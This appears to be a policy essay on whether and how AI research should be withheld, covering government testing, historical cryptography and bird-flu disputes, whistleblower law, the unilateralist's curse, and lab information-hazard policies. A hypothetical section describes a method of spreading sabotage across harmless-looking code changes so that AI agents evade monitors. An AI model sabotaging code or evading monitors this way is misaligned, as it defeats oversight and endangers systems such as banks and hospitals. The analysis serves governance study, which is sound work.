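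The US government's civilian testing centre has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in November (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and members of Congress began asking in August why its reports had stopped. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to a Politico story relayed in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Officials wanted to secure American systems first, which is a reasonable aim, but the request delays a check by a better-funded team outside the American government.

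### NSA reviews and outside auditors

According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for keeping this quiet are unclear. His overall view of the government's approach was favourable, but he names no models, so his report is hard to confirm. If he is right, companies whose compliance is officially voluntary may have little real choice. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether a model was held back because it was dangerous or to favour a competitor.

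AI companies are also adding their own checks. On September 29 six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, after the auditors have started work. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the time the standards are due.

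CNA's list of milestones does not include publishing the auditors' findings. Auditors of listed companies keep their working papers private but publish a signed opinion on the accounts, and they can refuse to give a clean opinion. AI auditors could do the same without revealing how a model works.

### When the NSA tried to review academic papers

Universities and the government fought over similar questions in the 1970s, when the NSA had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography. Academics at Stanford and MIT began publishing ways for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that presenting such work at conferences attended by foreigners could break arms-export rules. At one conference that autumn, Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself because the university's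 lawyer thought students would be more vulnerable if the government prosecuted.

The National Security Agency feared that open research on cryptography would teach foreign governments to protect their messages. In 1981 it won support for a voluntary arrangement under which researchers could send it papers before publication. But the dispute had become part of a larger one about whether American universities were helping the Soviet military, and the National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study that larger question.

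The Corson report (1982) found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but that very little of the damage came from open scientific communication. It recommended restricting university research only when the technology was moving quickly from basic science to use, had direct military applications, would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit, and was available only from the United States or from countries with equally tight controls.

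These conditions separate today's cases fairly well. An unpublished weakness in widely used encryption, known only to two American companies and the US government, would probably meet all of them. A general improvement in training methods would usually fail the last one, because Chinese companies publish their own research.

In 1985 President Ronald Reagan adopted much of this thinking in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control, agencies should classify the work. An agency that wants secrecy therefore has to meet the formal standard for classification, which makes vague pressure harder to justify.

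Fundamental research means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The directive distinguishes this from proprietary research, so the directive does little to protect safety work that a company never meant to release. It best protects university researchers, who mostly don't have access to the strongest models.

Open cryptography almost certainly made some foreign messages harder for the NSA to read. But the published methods came to protect online banking and shopping, and the field trained the academics who could assess Anthropic's lattice attack in November 2026.

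### Whistleblowers

If outsiders can't see the evidence, the public may depend on an insider who is willing to report a problem. That person's legal protections depend on the kind of secret involved.

Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from certain overnight flights. His agency fired him for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him because the disclosure was specifically prohibited only by the agency's regulations, not by a law passed by Congress. If the plan had been classified, the whistleblower law would not have protected a disclosure to a reporter.

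Private companies also restrict what employees can say. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, with their vested shares apparently at stake. After reporters exposed the practice, OpenAI dropped it and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Federal law lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. California's SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage serious risks at frontier developers when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it.

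Consider an engineer who believes that a company is hiding how well its model can attack power stations.

| Where the engineer learned it | Safest people to tell | Risk in telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own test | A manager, the state attorney general or a federal agency | Dismissal and a lawsuit |
| The NSA's classified result | An inspector general or, by a set procedure, the congressional intelligence committees | Prosecution and prison |

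SB 53's main outside channel for reporting a danger is the state attorney general, who normally has no authority to receive classified information. An engineer who learns of a danger from classified government information therefore usually can't use that channel, even if the same danger could be reported by someone who learned of it at the company. Courts have also not let people prosecuted under the Espionage Act of 1917 for leaking to the press defend themselves by arguing that the public benefited.

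The government's reason for this strictness is that a person with only some of the facts may misjudge the harm of disclosure. An engineer might think a finding is harmless to disclose without knowing that American spies rely on the same weakness. Sending the complaint to cleared officials lets someone who knows more decide.

Those officials may have their own reasons to do nothing. In 2019 an intelligence employee complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general judged the complaint urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence still did not send it to Congress within the seven days the law set. Congress received it only after the inspector general told the intelligence committees that it existed, and after weeks of public pressure.

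Company staff may have even less protection. Congress wrote most of the rules on classified whistleblowing for government employees and contractors, and added intelligence contractors only in 2018, five years after Edward Snowden's leak. Staff at a company that shares models under a voluntary framework may be neither, and Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that they could enforce. Congress could fix this by naming an inspector general who must hear their concerns and by protecting them from dismissal for raising concerns there.

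## Who decides what to withhold, and for how long

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in working encryption, and both kept the details private. When several groups hold the same dangerous finding, it stays secret only if all of them withhold it, so the timing of disclosure depends on the group least worried about it.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. It can arise even when every group wants what is best for everyone and honestly estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm, because each estimate contains some error. If publishing would be harmful, a single group that underrates the danger enough will publish, even if all the others judge correctly.

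Suppose five groups have each found a cheap way to remove the safeguards from any downloadable AI model, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues use a more general model, in which each group's estimate is the true value of publishing, V, plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one of N groups wrongly publishes is 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single group would then publish 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group publishes is about half with four groups and 58% with five.

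These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. Researchers who trained together and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, which would bring the 41% closer to 10%.

Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad not to publish measurements relevant to a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published in April anyway. Within days, two German scientists wrote to their government about the possibility of a bomb. The paper also prompted research in Britain, so it is hard to say whether publishing did more harm than good.

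### When one objection is enough

If each party has a veto, one mistaken objection can keep useful information from everyone. A software maker can hold up a warning that several firms have agreed to release together, and one nervous co-author can block a paper. If five people must all agree to release something useful, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, it has a 41% chance of staying secret.

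The table compares four rules, assuming that each of five groups independently has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful result | Chance of suppressing a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| All five must agree to publish | 0.001% | 41% |
| One chosen group decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Majority voting does much better overall than the other rules, but it works only if the groups know about each other and can discuss the finding, and the discussion may itself spread the hazard. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups that can't talk can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by imagining a vote among everyone able to publish, or by publishing only if the benefits look large enough to leave a margin for error. In one of their examples, the right margin nearly doubles when the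 number of groups rises from two to four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that people often mistake the curse for a flaw in collective action itself.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history is a problem for the proposal. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would probably have stayed silent if he had imagined a vote among people with the same clearance. They answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They also suggest that the imagined voters could include outsiders, who might well have wanted the papers released. Another online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses their admission to argue against the proposal.

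That second answer distinguishes two kinds of AI case. An employee thinking of exposing a company's misconduct already risks dismissal or prosecution, and the public has a strong claim to a say in the decision. A research group thinking of publishing a way around safeguards usually faces no such pressure and may gain prestige, so it has more reason to worry about the unilateralist's curse.

### MIRI's rule of not publishing

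The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff later drafted the treaty that would restrict AI research, announced a new rule in November 2018. Most of its results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit, according to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research.

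MIRI was trying to understand the basic principles of systems that pursue goals, and its staff couldn't predict where an insight would lead. They compared interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding errors in a calculation and makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make the computer faster, with probability theory, which looks equally harmless but became central to machine learning. A theory of safe AI could turn out to resemble either one.

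Researchers also reported shying away from ideas that might help people build more powerful AI, and said their brainstorming went further at closed retreats. The new rule let them explore ideas before considering whether to publish them.

MIRI expected that withholding its research would make it substantially harder to recruit and assess researchers, get comments from outsiders and show donors that its work deserved support. The secrecy also affected staff. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left in 2017, wrote in 2021 that MIRI had discouraged researchers from even asking one another about their projects, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed.

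In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the work or moved to new projects. Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He didn't mention secrecy as a cause, but it made it harder for outsiders to judge which explanation was right or avoid the same mistakes.

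Donors still supported MIRI, which received more than $6 million that year, and most of its research was still private by default. In 2023 it began to prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that it did so because technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether the 2018 rule was a good one.

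### Conjecture's named groups

Conjecture, a London AI company founded in 2022, tried to let its staff share more information without losing control of it. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of very powerful AI, and classes each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at one partner organisation. Conjecture uses the lists because, even if each of 30 people had a 95% chance of keeping every secret, there would be only a 21% chance that all of them did.

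A coordinator, initially chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to every secret. Employees may tell colleagues that they are working on a secret project but nothing more, which avoids the awkwardness Taylor described. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including the company's leaders, loses their job.

Under this policy, making something secret is much easier than releasing it. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. To make private work public, every member of the project must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If each of five members had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block 41% of useful results before any outsider saw them. This rule may be reasonable for a method of training AI faster, but it is a poor one for a safety test that other companies need.

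Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy can hurt productivity and that teams unaware of each other may duplicate work, but it did not measure either effect. It planned to review the policy every quarter. A later version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, passes the coordinator's duties down a list of job titles instead of named people, so the arrangement can still work when staff leave.

### Review boards for AI companies

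A review board can recommend what to publish, so that publication doesn't require unanimous consent. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed that each leading AI company set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would skim each paper, clear most for publication, and recommend full, partial or no publication for the rest. Each company would decide whether the board's recommendations were binding.

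Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten full reviews per company, since OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022. They suggested a deadline, such as two weeks, and urged researchers to consult the board before starting a project, when changing course is easy. They noted that a board member might fear retaliation for opposing a paper or model that the company's leaders were keen to release.

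Companies have adopted parts of this idea. Google DeepMind already had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, Anthropic said it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI and sends difficult cases to a formal review. Neither arrangement lets outsiders challenge a decision.

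### Navaie's disclosure procedure

Navaie, who found no outside checks in ten alignment papers, proposed a fuller procedure in July 2026. The goal is to publish the evidence for a safety claim while protecting anything that would aid misuse. Drug companies similarly keep their manufacturing methods private but publish trial plans and side effects.

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
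| Public | Code, data where the law allows, tests, overall results and a summary of what remains uncertain |
| Public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, plus a record of the reasons |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted people who will repeat the work or attack it |
| Delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material once the risk has fallen |

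A committee approves each restriction. It includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure still needs a named outside reviewer. Claims used to justify releasing a model require a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

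The committee must complete and sign a five-part form, and a missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. It then publishes a log entry giving the disclosure level, the types of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision and the members' names. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the restriction has continued past its date. At least half of the appeal committee's members must be new to the case.

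### Applying it to an invented paper

Suppose Ines Duarte, a fictional university researcher, studies monitors, the software that AI companies use to catch AI agents sabotaging their code. Her team finds a method for spreading sabotage over many harmless-looking changes. The method evades the monitors at three companies in 60 of 100 attempts, but in only eight after the team retrains the monitors.

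Duarte claims to have reduced a serious risk, so the committee needs an outside reviewer. It fills in the form as follows.

| Part of the form | Committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale | A dishonest engineer or an AI agent could sabotage code at any company with similar monitors |
| How plausible and serious the harm is | Plausible within weeks, and serious if the code runs in banks or hospitals |
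| Whether redaction or limited access would reduce it | Yes, because readers can follow the argument without the recipe |
| Disclosure level | Redacted paper now, recipe under controlled access, and delayed release of the recipe |
| When to reconsider | In six months, or sooner if all three companies have installed better monitors |

The paper gives the success rates, the number of attempts, the test design and the failures. The three companies and two independent laboratories receive the recipe. The committee chose to withhold it from others for six months because it guessed a 10% chance each month that another group would find the same recipe. That implies a chance of 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%, that somebody would find it within six months, so further secrecy would soon protect little.

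A student elsewhere then appeals because the team also withheld the examples it used to retrain the monitors, which the student needs to test the defence. A new committee finds that nine-tenths of the examples reveal nothing about the recipe and releases them. The first committee had withheld the whole file because sorting it was tedious, an easy mistake to make when nobody outside can object.

After six months, one company still hasn't installed a better monitor. Navaie's procedure requires the committee to consider wider release, and outsiders can appeal if the committee does nothing, but nothing is released automatically. Duarte's committee could keep extending the restriction for a company that never fixes its monitor. A firm deadline, like those used in coordinated disclosure, would put more pressure on the company.

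The procedure has other gaps. It doesn't specify how the committee votes, and a unanimity rule would bring back the problem of vetoes. The lead researcher sits on the committee and may want credit for publishing or a way to hide a weak result. Spies can also learn from the public log who knows the secret, which is a small risk for Duarte's recipe but a serious one for a weakness in encryption.

Navaie expects the rules to add paperwork, outside checks and committee time, and warns that this could favour rich laboratories. A laboratory that adopts the rules alone would also fall behind its competitors, so he wants journals, funders and regulators to require them. He tested only how consistently two people applied his standards, using three papers that both had scored. Nobody has yet tested whether the committees make good decisions.

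### The bird-flu papers

Biologists have more experience with such committees. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

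The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The next month leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

In March 2012 the board reversed itself after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the main findings of Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board heard that knowing the mutations could help scientists recognise dangerous viruses in the wild. Officials had also found no workable way to give the withheld details only to those who needed them. Both papers appeared by the end of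 June.

The board was right to change its mind when the facts changed, but its first recommendation depended on a controlled-access system that didn't exist. Redaction also came too late to hide the main idea, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. The board could only advise, and the editor of *Science* had said in 2005 that he would have published an earlier flu paper even against its advice.

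Wasil and colleagues cite a botulism case as an example of responsible restraint. Scientists who reported a new type of the toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked against it. Other laboratories later studied the strain and found that an existing antitoxin did work. The danger was smaller than the discoverers had thought, and wider sharing among specialists might have revealed this sooner.

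### Expiry dates

Under Executive Order 13526, an American official who classifies information must also choose a date or event, such as the end of a military operation, when the classification will end. If no earlier date is suitable, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25 for more sensitive material. Historically valuable records generally lose their classification automatically at 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption, for example to protect a spy or the design of a weapon of mass destruction. Restricted Data about nuclear weapons is classified without a preset end date.

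Automatic expiry means that whoever wants to keep a secret must act to extend it, whereas a review date lets an overworked committee keep it by doing nothing. But ten years is far too long for most AI research, because leading companies release major models every couple of months. Information about how well last year's model performed has little value to a rival but may still matter to a regulator.

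Wasil and colleagues proposed that researchers store a dated copy of a withheld paper in an encrypted archive and publish it once another team publishes much the same result. The researchers could also choose to publish it after a set time. The physicist Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he announced his law of springs as an anagram and revealed the answer two years later. The dated copy would prove who found the result first, but the team that published first would probably still get much of the credit.

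If every laboratory waited for another to publish a result before releasing its own, none would publish. Five companies could each hold the same result while universities that needed it went without. Either a time limit on withholding has to be compulsory, or the companies need a trusted body that can tell them when they hold the same result.

Whether withheld material needs a release date or only a review date depends on whether the danger fades. Details of a flaw that people are fixing, or measurements of an old model, should be released automatically on a set date unless someone makes a new case for secrecy. Instructions for making a dangerous virus may be just as harmful in 20 years, so a review date is enough.

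### Slow, captured or too cautious

Committees are often too slow for urgent cases. The flu papers took about six months from the board's first advice to publication, while attackers began trying to exploit the PHP flaws within ten weeks of their discovery. A committee can set general rules for software flaws in advance, so a researcher who finds one can report it privately the same day. For ordinary papers, a two-week deadline would work if publication went ahead whenever the committee missed it.

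A company can also capture its committee by choosing agreeable members or punishing those who object. Navaie's named signatures give members a reputation to protect, but an employee may care more about keeping a job. It would help to have outside members chosen by a university or a funder, and an inspector who read a random sample of the withheld files and checked whether each one described a danger. Without such an inspection, a company could call an embarrassing test result an information hazard, and the log would show only that it had withheld test results.

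Committees' tendency to be too cautious is harder to correct, because they face the same lopsided blame as officials who classify documents. Majority voting, appeals and automatic expiry all counteract this tendency. These measures matter most for results whose main use is defensive, such as Duarte's improved monitor.

A committee can't bind groups that don't answer to it. If Duarte's committee withholds the recipe and a laboratory in another country discovers it, that laboratory decides whether it becomes public. A panel shared by several companies would reduce the problem among its members, but rivals would have to trust the panel with their unpublished results, and one leak could expose all of them.
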